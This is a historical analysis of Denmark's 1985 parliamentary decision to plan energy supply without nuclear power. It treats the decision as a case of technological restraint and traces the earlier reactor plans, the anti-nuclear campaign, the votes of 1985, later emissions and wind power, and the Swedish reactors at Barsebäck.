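# Denmark's 1985 decision against nuclear power as a case of national technological restraint

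## Denmark's nuclear plans before 1974

On 29 March 1985 the Folketing, the Danish parliament, instructed the government to plan public energy supply without nuclear power. The motion passed by 79 votes to 67, according to *Danmark har klaret sig fint i 40 år uden atomkraft* ("Denmark has done fine for 40 years without nuclear power"), by the environmental campaigners Olesen, Pedersen and Bendsen (2025). Denmark has never had a nuclear power plant.

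The 1985 decision makes Denmark a possible case of technological restraint. Danish utilities had wanted reactors, foreign firms sold them, and Denmark had an obvious use for them because it ran mostly on imported oil in the early 1970s. How much Denmark gave up depends on what it already had before the dispute began, which was less than its fame in nuclear physics suggests.

### Restraint, deployment and moratorium

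Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that one could have and that promises real benefits. The core of this definition comes from *Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022), which collects historical cases to examine whether restraint over AI would be viable. The definition requires real benefits because it would be a mistake to count a state as restrained for not building a useless or impossible machine. Maas also warns of the opposite mistake, which is to undercount restraint because people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable. Both mistakes are easy to make about Denmark.

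AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test, looking for actors who passed up substantial value because of harms that would not directly affect them. Denmark meets this test only in part. Danes would have lived beside the reactors, but the radioactive waste would have outlasted everyone who voted on nuclear power.

Developing a technology means learning to make it work, through research, prototypes and trained engineers. Deploying it means putting it to use, which for a power reactor involves licensing it, building it and running it on the grid. A country can do one without the other. *The Failure of Nuclear Energy in Austria* (Forstner, 2020) recounts how Austria built a complete nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf but never started it, because a majority voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. The Danish resolution also concerned deployment. It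 governed energy planning, and two research reactors kept running for about another fifteen years. In practice, though, a decision against deployment can also limit development. The sponsors of a 2022 motion in the Folketing argued that the resolution had in effect ended any chance of public money for nuclear research.

A moratorium is a halt that is meant to be temporary or to last until a stated condition is met, while a permanent exclusion has no such end. SRM360, an information site on solar geoengineering, distinguishes a moratorium from a ban in the same way. The Danish decision is hard to classify as either. *Nuclear Energy in Denmark*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, calls it a moratorium in one place and a ban in another.

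An explanatory note to the resolution excluded nuclear power "with the knowledge and technology available today", which seems to allow the question to be reopened if the technology changes. The environment minister quoted that note a month later in a debate on reactor sites, recorded in the Folketing's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 43* (1985). Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party, which supported the exclusion, replied that there was no danger of anyone soon inventing something that would satisfy the majority. At least some supporters, then, did not expect the question to be reopened. Halts of this kind can also become more permanent over time. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, gives the example of the 1982 pause in commercial whaling, which began as a moratorium and became a de facto ban.

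### Bohr, the Atomic Energy Commission and Risø

Denmark took up nuclear physics early but was slow to move into nuclear power. Niels Bohr (1885–1962) won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the structure of the atom. In early 1939 physicists at his institute in Copenhagen verified nuclear fission experimentally for the first time, according to the World Nuclear Association. Fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium, produces a reactor's heat. Bohr later joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. His involvement slowed Danish work at first, because the American and British governments did not want him to pass on the project's findings. The restrictions loosened after President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a campaign to share and promote civilian nuclear technology, in 1953.

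The Danish Academy of Technical Sciences took the initiative, with seed money from a private foundation, and in 1955 the Folketing established the Atomic Energy Commission (Atomenergikommissionen) by law, with Bohr as chairman. Its immediate aim was to join Atoms for Peace and obtain fissile material from the United States. According to the historian Meyer's *Denmark Short Country Report* (2019), the Commission's 24 members included ten academic scientists, seven representatives of industry, three of the trade unions and three of the utilities, which would have to buy and run any power reactor. The one senior civil servant who linked the Commission to the government, Hans Henrik Koch, was a personal friend of Bohr's.

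The Social Democrats of the 1950s believed science would bring prosperity, and their finance minister, Viggo Kampmann, funded the Commission generously. The money's most visible use was to build Risø, a research centre on 250 hectares beside Roskilde Fjord, west of Copenhagen. Its first reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 15 August 1957, in what Danish Decommissioning's *Timeline of the facilities* describes as an empty field. Risø officially opened on 6 June 1958, with the royal couple present. By 1960 it accounted for 40 per cent of all spending at Danish technological research centres. Although that figure doesn't cover all Danish science, it was a very large commitment to one technology for a small country.

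Risø used its three research reactors to train staff and produce radioactive isotopes for science and medicine. None of them generated electricity. The largest produced 10 megawatts of heat, whereas Zwentendorf was designed to generate 700 megawatts of electricity, which would have required roughly 2,100 megawatts of heat. Risø gave Denmark reactor physicists, safety specialists and considerable prestige, but no experience of building or running a nuclear power station.

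Atomic energy was popular with the Danish public in those years. In the summer of 1955 the United States Information Service, working with Danish scientists, brought an exhibition called *Atomet i hverdagen* ("The Atom in Everyday Life") to Copenhagen, Aarhus and Odense. About 140,000 people attended, in a country of about 4.5 million. In a poll afterwards, 84 per cent of respondents had heard or read of peaceful uses of atomic energy, and a large majority viewed it favourably. The poll does not establish how much the exhibition contributed to these results.

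The US government had its own reasons to pay for the first exhibition. Neutralism was popular in Denmark, which put the American presence in Greenland at some risk, and Danish power stations depended on coal from the Eastern bloc, particularly Poland. A second exhibition, in Copenhagen in October 1957, had a more Danish character. It drew 134,515 visitors in ten days and presented nuclear power as the source of cheap electricity for the new electric kitchen. Neither exhibition led directly to a decision on nuclear power, but they show that the opposition of the 1970s was not a fixed Danish trait. Meyer finds that civilian nuclear power was not controversial in the 1950s and 1960s.

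### A Danish reactor without a buyer

Risø's scientists wanted to design their own power reactor, and their choice of design depended on the fuel. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Each split releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting the next nucleus, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down.

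Ordinary water is a good moderator, but it also absorbs many of the neutrons. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms are of the heavier kind called deuterium, absorbs far fewer. That difference divides reactors into two families:

| | Heavy-water reactor | Light-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Heavy water | Ordinary water |
| Fuel | Can run on natural uranium | Needs enriched uranium, with the share of uranium-235 raised to a few per cent |
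| Fuel source open to Denmark | Greenland, in principle | Foreign enrichment plants |

The Danish design was the Deuterium-moderated, Organic-cooled Reactor (DOR), which used heavy water to slow neutrons and an oil-like organic liquid to carry away heat. Much of its appeal was national self-sufficiency in fuel. Greenland, then a Danish county, had uranium, and a DOR could have used it without help from the few countries that owned enrichment plants. The planners also hoped for exports.

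Denmark abandoned the DOR reactor in 1963. The utilities did not want to buy it because nobody could demonstrate its "economy and reliability". Meyer attributes their refusal to a project too big for the resources Denmark could give it, and to managers at Risø with too little experience of running one. The make-up of the Commission probably contributed as well. It had ten academics and three utility representatives, and had spent years on a reactor that the utilities, the only possible customers, had not asked for. The utilities and industry had already set up a company, Danatom, to gather reactor knowledge independently of Risø. Later attempts to develop a reactor with Swedish firms, and then a common Nordic one, also failed.

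The DOR failed commercially. No movement opposed it, and no minister or parliament rejected it because of its risks, so this was not a case of restraint. Cheap oil from the Middle East, which fuelled Danish growth from the late 1950s until 1973, also left the utilities with little reason to take a risk on reactors.

When the utilities returned to nuclear power, they looked for reactors abroad. Elsam, the joint organisation of power companies in Jutland and Funen, became interested in building plants in 1971. A Canadian heavy-water reactor would have kept open the option of using uranium from Greenland, but it could not be supplied with the safety documentation that Denmark required. That left light-water reactors, which would need imported enriched uranium.

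This outcome shaped the later debate. Supporters of nuclear power could argue that it would end Denmark's reliance on foreign oil, and critics could answer that both the reactor and its fuel would come from abroad. The outcome also left nuclear power with few supporters in Danish industry. Some engineering firms, including the shipbuilders Burmeister & Wain and Helsingør Skibsværft, hoped for orders for boilers and fittings, but no Danish company had a reactor to sell. The Folketing later gave up only the use of foreign reactors, so Denmark had less to lose than a state with its own reactor industry.

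Risø had needed a new purpose, and in 1967 it took on regulating nuclear power while its researchers continued to recommend nuclear power. The authorities tried to separate the two roles in September 1973 by creating a Nuclear Inspectorate. But the inspectorate still answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, and its ten employees kept their offices at Risø, so critics continued to doubt its independence.

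### Oil, Elsam and the events of 1973

In 1970 oil supplied about 88 per cent of Denmark's energy. It heated homes and fuelled many power stations, and nearly all of it was imported. Denmark was therefore among the rich countries most exposed when Arab producers cut their exports in October 1973 and the price of crude rose roughly fourfold within months.

Elsam presented its plans for nuclear plants that December. The oil crisis had made them urgent, but Elsam had been studying possible sites since 1971. Fuel for its oil-fired stations was already becoming expensive, and its planners considered nuclear power the best remedy available.

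The Danish power sector was an unlikely place for a nuclear programme. Denmark had many small suppliers and only two larger organisations, Elsam and Kraftimport, whereas France had a single state company that could order reactors in series. Elsam, formed in 1956, connected the grid of seven power stations in the west. The industry had set up Kraftimport in 1954 to import Swedish electricity and connect regional grids. Neither was large enough to consider reactors until the early 1970s. Critics soon argued that large central plants did not suit a country of small firms and local supply. Their objection was partly a matter of taste, but they described the existing system accurately.

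Elsam faced almost no legal obstacles to building a nuclear plant. A 1962 act allowed the minister of education to authorise one without a vote in the Folketing. When the act was passed, every reactor in Denmark was a research reactor of 10 megawatts or less, and by 1973 many people inside and outside parliament thought the act inadequate for commercial power stations.

Politics had also become much less predictable. The October 1972 referendum on joining the European Community had split the country, and the "landslide" election of December 1973, held in the same month that Elsam presented its plans, doubled the number of parties in the Folketing from five to ten. Any government would now need several parties to form a majority, and some of those parties were new and had no settled view on energy. Yet one minister could still license a reactor alone, and that rule became a particular target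 of OOA (Organisationen til Oplysning om Atomkraft, the Organisation for Nuclear Information), the campaign group that opponents of Elsam's plans founded in early 1974.

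## The public dispute and the parliamentary vote, 1974 to 1985

### OOA's demand for a delay

OOA grew out of a three-day meeting in June 1973, half a year before Elsam presented its plans. Young Christians from the Danish section of the International Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, met in Lyngby, north of Copenhagen, to choose a cause. Influenced by the debate over *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the strain that economic growth puts on natural resources, they chose nuclear power as the most concrete example of growth without regard for its consequences. Members of NOAH, a Danish environmental group, and of two peace organisations later joined them. According to Meyer, the founders chose a neutral name so that the organisation would appeal widely and seem credible.

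At its first press conference, on 31 January 1974, OOA asked for a three-year delay rather than a ban, so that Denmark could study the problems of nuclear power, reassess other energy sources and draw up a long-term energy policy. It wanted the Folketing, instead of the minister of education, to decide on licences, and it wanted a publicly funded information campaign in which both sides would have a say. OOA said a quick licence from the minister would be a "panikbeslutning", a panic decision.

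These demands concerned procedure, so a party could accept them while still undecided about reactors. In May 1974, when OOA was less than five months old, the Folketing postponed the law on authorising nuclear power stations and removed the minister's power to make the decision.

### The Energy Information Committee

Public money followed on 12 June 1974, when the minister of commerce, Nyboe Andersen, set up the Energy Information Committee (Energioplysningsudvalget) after consulting the national council for adult education. Local groups applied to it for grants to hold meetings, run study circles or put on exhibitions. The grants could also pay for a foreign expert's visit. The Committee sent the groups suggested topics, reading lists, films and names of speakers. One project gave people money to study how their town used energy and where it could use less.

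Uffe Geertsen, an engineer who taught at a folk high school, ran the Committee's office. Folk high schools are adult education colleges that date from the nineteenth century and are open to everyone. Danes held them in high regard, which probably made the programme harder to dismiss as propaganda. The Committee also published six books for lay readers. The volume on nuclear power included contributions from utilities, industry, trade unions and OOA. C.U. Linderstrøm-Lang of Risø and Niels I. Meyer, a more critical professor at the technical university, wrote its overview.

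The organisers said they had reached 150,000 people, about 3 per cent of the population. Nobody formally evaluated the programme, so its effect on opinion is unknown. It certainly helped OOA, whose local groups used the grants very actively. Mathews writes in *Mission fulfilled* that OOA was financed only by voluntary donations, but that can't be true of the local groups.

Conservatives in the Folketing complained that the state was paying for anti-nuclear activism. The Social Democrats defended the Committee in debate but did not fund it for another year, and its work ended in 1976. The complaint had some basis. Both sides could apply, but grants for local meetings helped a movement with many local groups and little money more than they helped Elsam or Risø. The resentment lasted until at least November 1979, when the Conservative Annelise Gotfredsen warned against another "Uffe Geertsen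 committee", according to Folketingstidende's *Forslag til lov om folkeafstemning om atomkraft i Danmark* (1979), the official record of that debate.

### The arguments and the experts

Supporters of nuclear power based their case mainly on the oil crisis. They argued that electricity consumption would keep growing, that cheap oil was gone, and that only reactors could meet demand at a reasonable price. They thought accidents were unlikely and would become rarer with experience, and they expected engineers to solve the problem of waste. In the 1979 debate, Lawaetz of the Progress Party, an anti-tax party, added that reactors had been running for twenty years, would create jobs and would make Denmark less dependent on countries such as Iran.

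Opponents replied that someone would have to guard the waste for a very long time, and that even an unlikely accident could do enormous damage. They also feared that nuclear power would concentrate economic and political power, because reactors need heavy protection and large organisations to run them. The writer Robert Jungk, whom OOA invited to Copenhagen in 1979, called the end point of this process the "Atomstaat", or nuclear state. Engineers could not answer such objections, and OOA concluded that society should decide the matter, not technicians. Many opponents wanted small local plants, energy saving and renewable sources instead. Folketingstidende records that the Left Socialists proposed an energy policy along these lines in the 1975–76 session, with motions on wind power, natural gas, insulation and power stations that also heat homes.

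The dispute was partly about what kind of society Denmark should be, so better safety studies could settle only part of it. Even so, both sides relied heavily on scientists. OOA brought in critics from abroad, who had scientific standing and no stake in the Danish dispute. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish Nobel laureate in physics, spoke in Copenhagen in April 1976, and Amory Lovins, an American critic of centralised energy supply, visited four times between 1975 and 1979.

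Scientists and engineers at Risø answered in book reviews, opinion pieces and letters to newspapers. The engineer Heinz Hansen was one of the most active. Risø's advocates attacked the visitors' science and sometimes their politics, describing them as left-wingers who ignored dangerous reactors in socialist countries. In 1976 Hansen helped to found REO (Reel Energi Oplysning, "Real Energy Information"), along with people from Elsam, the Niels Bohr Institute and the Liberal Party's energy commission. OOA's sticker said "no, thanks" to nuclear power, and REO's read "Hvad ellers?" ("What else?"). REO was well funded, with 340,000 kroner in 1977, but had only 1,100 members by 1978.

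The utilities sometimes hurt their own case. Mathews reports that an Elsam director told opponents they could discuss as much as they liked, but "we are going to have atomic power in Denmark". The remark must have sounded like confirmation to people who already thought the decision undemocratic.

### The postponement of 1976

In May 1976 Denmark adopted Act no. 244, on safety and environmental conditions at nuclear installations. A few months later the Social Democratic government of Anker Jørgensen put off the decision on licensing because, it said, questions about waste storage and reactor safety remained open.

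There were political reasons too. The Social Democrats largely favoured nuclear power, but two years of public argument had divided them, and opinion was moving against reactors. Olesen and colleagues write that OOA collected 168,498 signatures in six weeks that year, from about one Dane in thirty. Opposition was strongest where Elsam might build. At Søra in northern Jutland, 90 per cent of local people signed against a plant, and at Gyllingnæs, near Aarhus, 87 per cent did. Signature drives of this kind overstate opposition somewhat, since neighbours can see who refuses, but any government could still expect resistance at either site.

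OOA had asked for a three-year pause, but the government's pause had no end date and was to last until Denmark had a solution for the waste. This makes it a moratorium in the strict sense. The utilities now had to show that they could dispose of the waste before they could get permission to build reactors.

### Marches, polls and the 1979 letter

The postponement left OOA with no Danish reactor to stop, and Barsebäck, just across the water in Sweden, became its main target. OOA kept working in Denmark through a central office and local groups across the country, which made decisions by consensus at national meetings. It stayed independent of the political parties and did not use violence.

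In August 1978 about 50,000 people joined OOA's marches to planned reactor sites. Polls after the marches found 53 per cent of Danes against nuclear power, 32 per cent in favour and 15 per cent on neither side. The polls cannot separate the effect of the marches from that of four years of debate. The favourable poll of 1955 had asked about peaceful uses of atomic energy in general, so the results are not directly comparable, but support had clearly fallen a long way.

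After the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, OOA gathered some 320,000 signatures on a letter asking Jørgensen to demand that Sweden close Barsebäck. Because the letter concerned a Swedish plant, it is only indirect evidence of what the signatories thought about Danish reactors.

### The promised referendum and the salt domes

Jørgensen's government had not given up on nuclear power. On 6 November 1979 the prime minister told the Folketing that it should be part of a varied energy supply, provided that reactors were safe enough and Denmark had a satisfactory way to dispose of the waste. Three weeks later the energy minister, Poul Nielson, said that if the government found both conditions met, it would introduce a short bill to bring the 1976 act into force. If the Folketing passed the bill, voters would accept or reject it in a binding referendum.

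Nuclear power therefore needed approval from the government, the Folketing and the voters. A referendum could be held only if the Folketing approved first. The Progress Party wanted a referendum on a fixed date regardless of the Folketing's position, and in 1979 it proposed this for the fifth time. All the other parties that spoke opposed the proposal, for different reasons. The Socialist People's Party, for example, wanted voters to choose between two complete energy plans, one with nuclear power and one without, but the plan without nuclear power did not yet exist.

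Nielson expected the studies of waste and safety to be ready by the end of 1980, but the authorities published their assessments only in March 1984. By then a Conservative-led coalition was in office, and its environment minister, Chr. Christensen, summarised the results for the Folketing in May. His summary is in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om ekstraordinære beskæftigelsesfremmende foranstaltninger* (1984), a record named after an unrelated employment bill.

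The utilities had drilled two holes about 3,400 metres deep into a salt dome, a large underground body of salt, on the island of Mors in northern Jutland. They planned for 6,000 megawatts of reactors running for 25 years. After reprocessing, the most radioactive waste from these reactors would be about 700 cubic metres of glass in thick steel containers. The utilities concluded that a Danish salt dome could hold it safely.

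The environment agency agreed that existing technology was good enough to build the store in a suitable dome. It also agreed that the salt in the drill samples was pure, but the fieldwork could not establish how far salt of that quality extended. The containers would probably last 10,000 years in such salt, but wet salt could corrode through them.

The agency was more confident about reactors. It estimated that a new reactor had a less than one in 10 million chance per year of an accident with a serious radioactive release. The very worst accidents might cause several hundred immediate deaths and slightly raise mortality for decades. The agency concluded that Denmark could use nuclear power as safely as countries with long experience of it. The government sent the agency's reports to universities, the utilities, Risø, OOA, REO and others, whose replies ranged from fully accepting the reports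 to calling them unusable.

### The votes of March and April 1985

The Social Democrats, now in opposition, did not wait for the government to act on these findings. On 29 March 1985 their member Jytte Hilden moved a resolution instructing the government to base public energy planning on the assumption "at atomkraft ikke vil blive anvendt" ("that nuclear power will not be used"). It passed by 12 votes, against the wishes of the minority government. People in the public gallery cheered, and the Folketing's chairman had to quiet them.

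On 30 April the Folketing voted by 74 to 62 to release the 15 sites that the state had reserved for reactors (Christensen's report a year earlier had counted 16). Folketingstidende's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om ophævelse af arealreservationer til a-kraftværker* (1985) lists how the parties voted:

| For releasing the sites | Against |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | Conservatives |
| Socialist People's Party | Liberals |
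| Social Liberals | Centre Democrats |
| Left Socialists | Christian People's Party |
| Progress Party | Free Democrats |

The vote was not simply for or against nuclear power. The Progress Party still complained that voters had not had their referendum, but it thought leaving the land idle after the March decision would be a waste.

The Liberal Hanne Severinsen objected that the majority was not only locking nuclear power in a drawer but also throwing away the key. Meyer, too, sees the release of the reserved sites as a way to make the March decision irreversible. The Social Democrat Dorte Bennedsen gave a more ordinary reason for it, saying that the reservations prevented municipalities from using the land. According to Folketingstidende, the minority on the committee that handled the motion thought the Folketing could have started by shrinking the safety zones around the sites. "Irreversible"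 is too strong, because a later Folketing could reserve land again, though people might have built on it by then.

### What the resolution bound

The 1985 decision, often called "the ban", is a parliamentary resolution (*folketingsbeslutning*), not a statute, and its wording addresses only the government. A Danish bill goes through three readings and needs royal assent. The Ministry of Health's *Act on Nuclear Installations* (1962), for example, opens with the king's consent. A resolution has only two readings. On 30 April 1985 the chairman sent a newly passed bill on water pollution to the prime minister, but only notified the environment minister of the vote on the reactor sites.

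The resolution therefore did not make it an offence for a company to build a reactor. But the government would have taken a political risk by ignoring it, because a Danish government can fall if a majority in the Folketing turns against it. Christensen opposed releasing the sites but said the government would "naturally" do so. Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party thanked him with some irony, remarking that such promises could no longer be taken for granted.

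The resolution did not repeal the 1962 and 1976 acts, which still governed licensing. In 1979, the 1976 act had still needed a further law to bring it into force. A utility could in theory still have applied for a licence after the resolution, but parliament had instructed the government to plan without reactors.

Research remained legal, and so did imports of nuclear electricity from Sweden. The resolution did not immediately end public funding, since Auken complained in April 1985 that the state was still pouring kroner into nuclear power.

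Parliament could reverse the 1985 resolution simply by passing another. Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om, at offentlig energiplanlægning tilrettelægges ud fra, at atomkraft* (2022) proposed to do this with one sentence that would instruct the government to plan on the assumption that Denmark can use nuclear power.

### Why Denmark rejected nuclear power

OOA's influence is easiest to see in 1974. Elsam had applied for licences, one minister could grant them, and the oil crisis gave that minister a strong reason to do so. Many members of the Folketing already thought the 1962 act inadequate for large power stations, so they might have intervened without OOA. But OOA gave them a specific alternative, and the Folketing accepted most of it within months. The movement explains the final decision less well. Opponents outnumbered supporters in the polls of 1978, yet a year later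 the government still wanted nuclear power.

The Social Democrats changed their position between 1979 and 1985, and party politics probably explains much of the timing. In government they were responsible for the electricity supply and had to hold a divided party together, but in opposition they could side with the sceptical public and the parties to their left, and defeat a minority government. Meyer also gives considerable weight to divisions within and between the parties. If the Social Democrats had still been in office in 1985, it seems more likely that they would have postponed the decision again than excluded nuclear power.

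Meyer counts the lack of a convincing solution for waste among the reasons for the 1985 decision. But the official evidence had become more favourable to nuclear power since 1976. The doubts about the salt at Mors were real, but they were a reason for more drilling, which the majority did not ask for. Waste seems to have been a good reason to wait in 1976 but only a supporting reason to refuse in 1985.

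The delay also weakened the energy-supply argument for nuclear power. While the politicians waited, power companies switched many stations from oil to coal, and Denmark decided to develop its natural gas in the North Sea. Christensen's report mentioned a general slowdown in new orders for power stations, which would fit with slower growth in demand. A large reactor is hard to justify when a country needs little new capacity. These changes resulted partly from the postponement, since the utilities needed another fuel in the meantime, but they made it much easier to refuse nuclear power in 1985 than it would have been in 1974.

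The Three Mile Island accident probably strengthened the opposition, although the government still favoured nuclear power afterwards. The Chernobyl disaster cannot explain the vote, because it happened thirteen months later, in April 1986.

Without the protests, Elsam would more likely than not have received a licence for a first reactor in the mid-1970s. The largest party was mostly in favour, the law was permissive and Denmark urgently needed a substitute for oil. It is much less certain that Elsam would have completed the four plants it planned. The first would probably still have been under construction in 1979, when Three Mile Island gave governments a reason to reconsider, and Austrian voters had already rejected a finished plant.

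## Energy supply without nuclear power, 1985 to 2026

### What filled the gap

By 1985 Danish power companies had largely finished switching from oil to coal, which supplied about nine-tenths of the country's electricity. Wind supplied well under 1 per cent. The table gives each source's share of Danish generation in per cent. The 2024 shares come from the World Nuclear Association, and most of the earlier shares are approximate.

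| Source | 1985 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 90 | 46 | 44 | 5 |
| Oil | most of the rest | 12 | 2 | under 1 |
| Natural gas | under 1 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| Biomass and waste | under 1 | 5 | 14 | 23 |
| Wind | under 1 | 12 | 20 | 58 |
| Solar | 0 | 0 | under 1 | 11 |

Coal's share of Danish electricity generation halved between 1985 and 2000, and North Sea gas contributed about twice as much to the decline as wind did. The share then changed little until 2010, after which wind and biomass replaced most of the remaining coal. Assuming coal stations emitted a typical 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) per megawatt-hour, their emissions fell from roughly 15 million tonnes in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2024.

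The biomass share makes the record look somewhat better than it is. Much of the biomass is wood, some of it imported as pellets from the United States, Canada and the Baltic states. Emissions accounts normally treat wood as carbon-neutral at the power station, although burning it releases CO2 that forests take years to reabsorb. The government that took office in June 2026 wants to phase out imported biomass, as Gelbjerg-Hansen and Østergaard (2026) report in *Regeringen vil udfase udskældt energikilde* ("The government wants to phase out a much-criticised energy source").

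Shares of generation also leave out Denmark's large electricity trade. In 2020 Denmark imported 18.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) and exported 12.7 TWh, so net imports covered about 18 per cent of its supply. In 2022 trade was close to balance. The 2022 figures are safer to use than those for 2024 because the World Nuclear Association's 2024 figures conflict with each other. It lists large net exports that would have left Danish users with under 28 TWh, but its figure for consumption per head implies about 31 TWh.

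Trading electricity with its neighbours also allows Denmark to rely heavily on wind, and their power stations helped it replace coal. When the wind drops, western Denmark can draw on Norwegian hydropower. When it blows hard, Denmark exports electricity and Norway saves water in its reservoirs. In 2009 CEPOS, a Danish free-market think tank, estimated that Denmark itself used only about half of its wind power. A Danish research project disputed this estimate, and the American institute that paid for the CEPOS study had wanted to rebut President Obama's praise of Danish wind power.

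### Did the 1985 vote create the wind industry?

The Danish wind industry is older than the 1985 vote against nuclear power, which people sometimes credit with creating it. Christian Riisager, a carpenter, was selling small grid-connected turbines by the mid-1970s. Teachers and students at the Tvind schools in western Jutland finished a 2-megawatt turbine in 1978. Makers of farm machinery and other steel goods, including Vestas, entered the business around 1980.

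The early subsidies and exports that supported Denmark's wind industry did not depend on the Folketing excluding reactors. From 1979 the state paid 30 per cent of the price of any turbine approved by a test station at Risø, the nuclear research centre. In the first half of the 1980s Danish firms also sold thousands of turbines to California, where tax credits had created sudden demand.

The utilities were less keen, and agreements with them mattered a great deal. In 1984 they agreed on terms for connecting private turbines to the grid and buying the power, so a group of neighbours could estimate their earnings before investing. In December 1985, nine months after the vote, the utilities also agreed with the government to build 100 megawatts of wind power themselves. The vote most plausibly made a difference here, because planners who could no longer count on reactors had more reason to press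 for alternatives. But 100 megawatts of turbines running at a quarter of capacity produce only about 0.2 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of Danish generation at the time.

The long dispute before the vote probably helped wind power more than the vote did. It gave opponents of nuclear power a reason to propose an alternative, and many people who wanted small local plants went on to buy or build turbines.

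The vote may have mattered more for the reactors it prevented. The utilities had planned for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Running 80 per cent of the time, it would have produced about 42 TWh a year, more than Denmark's entire generation in 2024. A programme of that size would have left very little room for wind, but one or two reactors would have left more. Whether Denmark had to choose between nuclear and wind therefore depends heavily on how many reactors it would have built.

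### One reactor in place of coal

A rough calculation shows what the decision cost in emissions. Suppose Elsam had built one 900-megawatt reactor and it ran 80 per cent of the time:

0.9 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 6.3 TWh a year

If every megawatt-hour replaced coal power at 0.9 tonnes of CO2:

6.3 million megawatt-hours × 0.9 tonnes = 5.7 million tonnes a year

That comes to about 114 million tonnes over the twenty years from 1990 to 2010, a large amount for one power station in a small country.

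The calculation assumes that the reactor replaces coal one for one, that it does not slow the growth of wind or gas, and that the emissions from building it and making its fuel are small enough to ignore. It also leaves out heating. Many Danish coal stations heated nearby homes as well as generating electricity, so with a reactor at a remote site those homes would have needed another source of heat. That would have reduced the saving, possibly by a good deal.

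The assumption that the reactor would have replaced coal is reasonable up to about 2010, when Denmark still generated roughly 17 TWh from coal. It fails for 2024, when coal and gas together produced only 2.7 TWh. Even if the reactor had replaced all of this, Denmark's emissions would have been only about 2 million tonnes lower. The rest of the reactor's output would have displaced wind, solar or biomass, or been exported. Exports might still have replaced coal in Germany, but the resulting cut would have been in German emissions.

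Delay matters because the savings were largest at the start. Opening a reactor in 1995 instead of 1990 would have reduced the total savings by 28 million tonnes, a loss that could not have been recovered later.

The cost of each tonne saved depends on the cost of building the plant. *Small Modular Reactors in Denmark* (Ikonen, Lindroos and colleagues, 2026) puts recently completed large reactors in the European Union and the United States at 7,000 to 8,000 dollars per kilowatt. South Korea has built them for 3,500, and estimates for several troubled Western projects exceed 12,000. For 900 megawatts, spread over the 114 million tonnes, that is about 28 dollars a tonne at Korean costs, around 60 at ordinary Western costs and 95 or more for a troubled project. These figures leave out interest and running costs, as well as the savings on coal that Denmark would not have had to buy. A Danish reactor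 ordered in the 1970s would have had a different price, but as the first plant in a country without nuclear experience, it would probably have cost more than the Korean ones.

The main drawback of Denmark's 1985 decision was two decades of higher emissions than it would have had with nuclear power. Hardly anyone in the Folketing was considering CO2 at the time.

### Barsebäck and the limits of a national decision

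The Folketing had no power over the Swedish nuclear plant at Barsebäck, close to Denmark, where one reactor had started in 1975 and a second in 1977. From 1976 OOA marched there with Swedish groups. Its best-known slogan covered both parts of its programme: Barsebäck out, sun and wind in.

The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 made the weakness of Denmark's position obvious. Radioactive material from a reactor more than 1,000 kilometres away had reached Scandinavia, and Copenhagen lay about 20 kilometres from Sweden's Barsebäck plant. The Folketing called on Sweden to close the plant but could not force it to, and the reactors ran for many more years.

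Sweden closed Barsebäck's first reactor in 1999 and its second in 2005. Swedish voters had backed a nuclear phase-out in a 1980 referendum, and the Swedish parliament decided on the closure. Danish pressure probably helped make Barsebäck the first plant chosen, since it was near both Copenhagen and Malmö and had strained relations between the two countries for two decades, but Denmark could not have closed it alone. The closure may have raised emissions at first, because Danish coal stations were among those that could replace the lost power.

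Denmark has also continued to use nuclear electricity. About 40 per cent of the power it imports from Sweden is nuclear, according to the World Nuclear Association. These imports break no rule, but they mean that Denmark has been less thorough in avoiding reliance on reactors than in avoiding hosting them and their waste.

Nuclear power may return to Barsebäck. In June 2026 the company Nordic Baseload Power applied for Swedish state aid to build two reactors there with a combined capacity of 2,500 megawatts, according to B.T.'s *Ny atomkraft tæt på Malmø og København kommer et skridt nærmere* (2026) ("New nuclear power near Malmö and Copenhagen comes a step closer"). The company hopes to start the first reactor well before 2035, but Uniper, which owns the site, does not intend to provide the land.

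Voxmeter polled just over 1,000 Danes about the nuclear reactors planned at Barsebäck in Sweden. *Poll shows many Danes worried about planned nuclear reactors at Barsebäck* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a Swedish news story, reports that 39.5 per cent were concerned and over 38 per cent thought the reactors should not be built. Opposition is substantial but short of a majority, and Danes may feel differently about reactors in Denmark, which would bring the country both jobs and waste.

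Other Swedish plans are further along. The state is becoming part-owner of a company planning reactors at Ringhals, on the west coast, according to the government announcement *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* ("Next big step for new nuclear power in Sweden"; Regeringskansliet, 2026). *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that the centre-right parties forming Sweden's next government agreed in late November to keep the focus on nuclear power. Danish imports could therefore contain more nuclear power in the 2030s and 2040s whatever the Folketing decides.

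### The vote of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 the Folketing debated the ban and adopted a short statement that wind and solar would remain the cornerstone of Danish energy supply and that conventional nuclear power was not relevant in Denmark. The statement also noted that the government would analyse new nuclear technologies and the consequences of lifting the ban. Two-thirds of members backed an investigation, according to World Nuclear News' *Denmark begins study on potential use of nuclear energy*.

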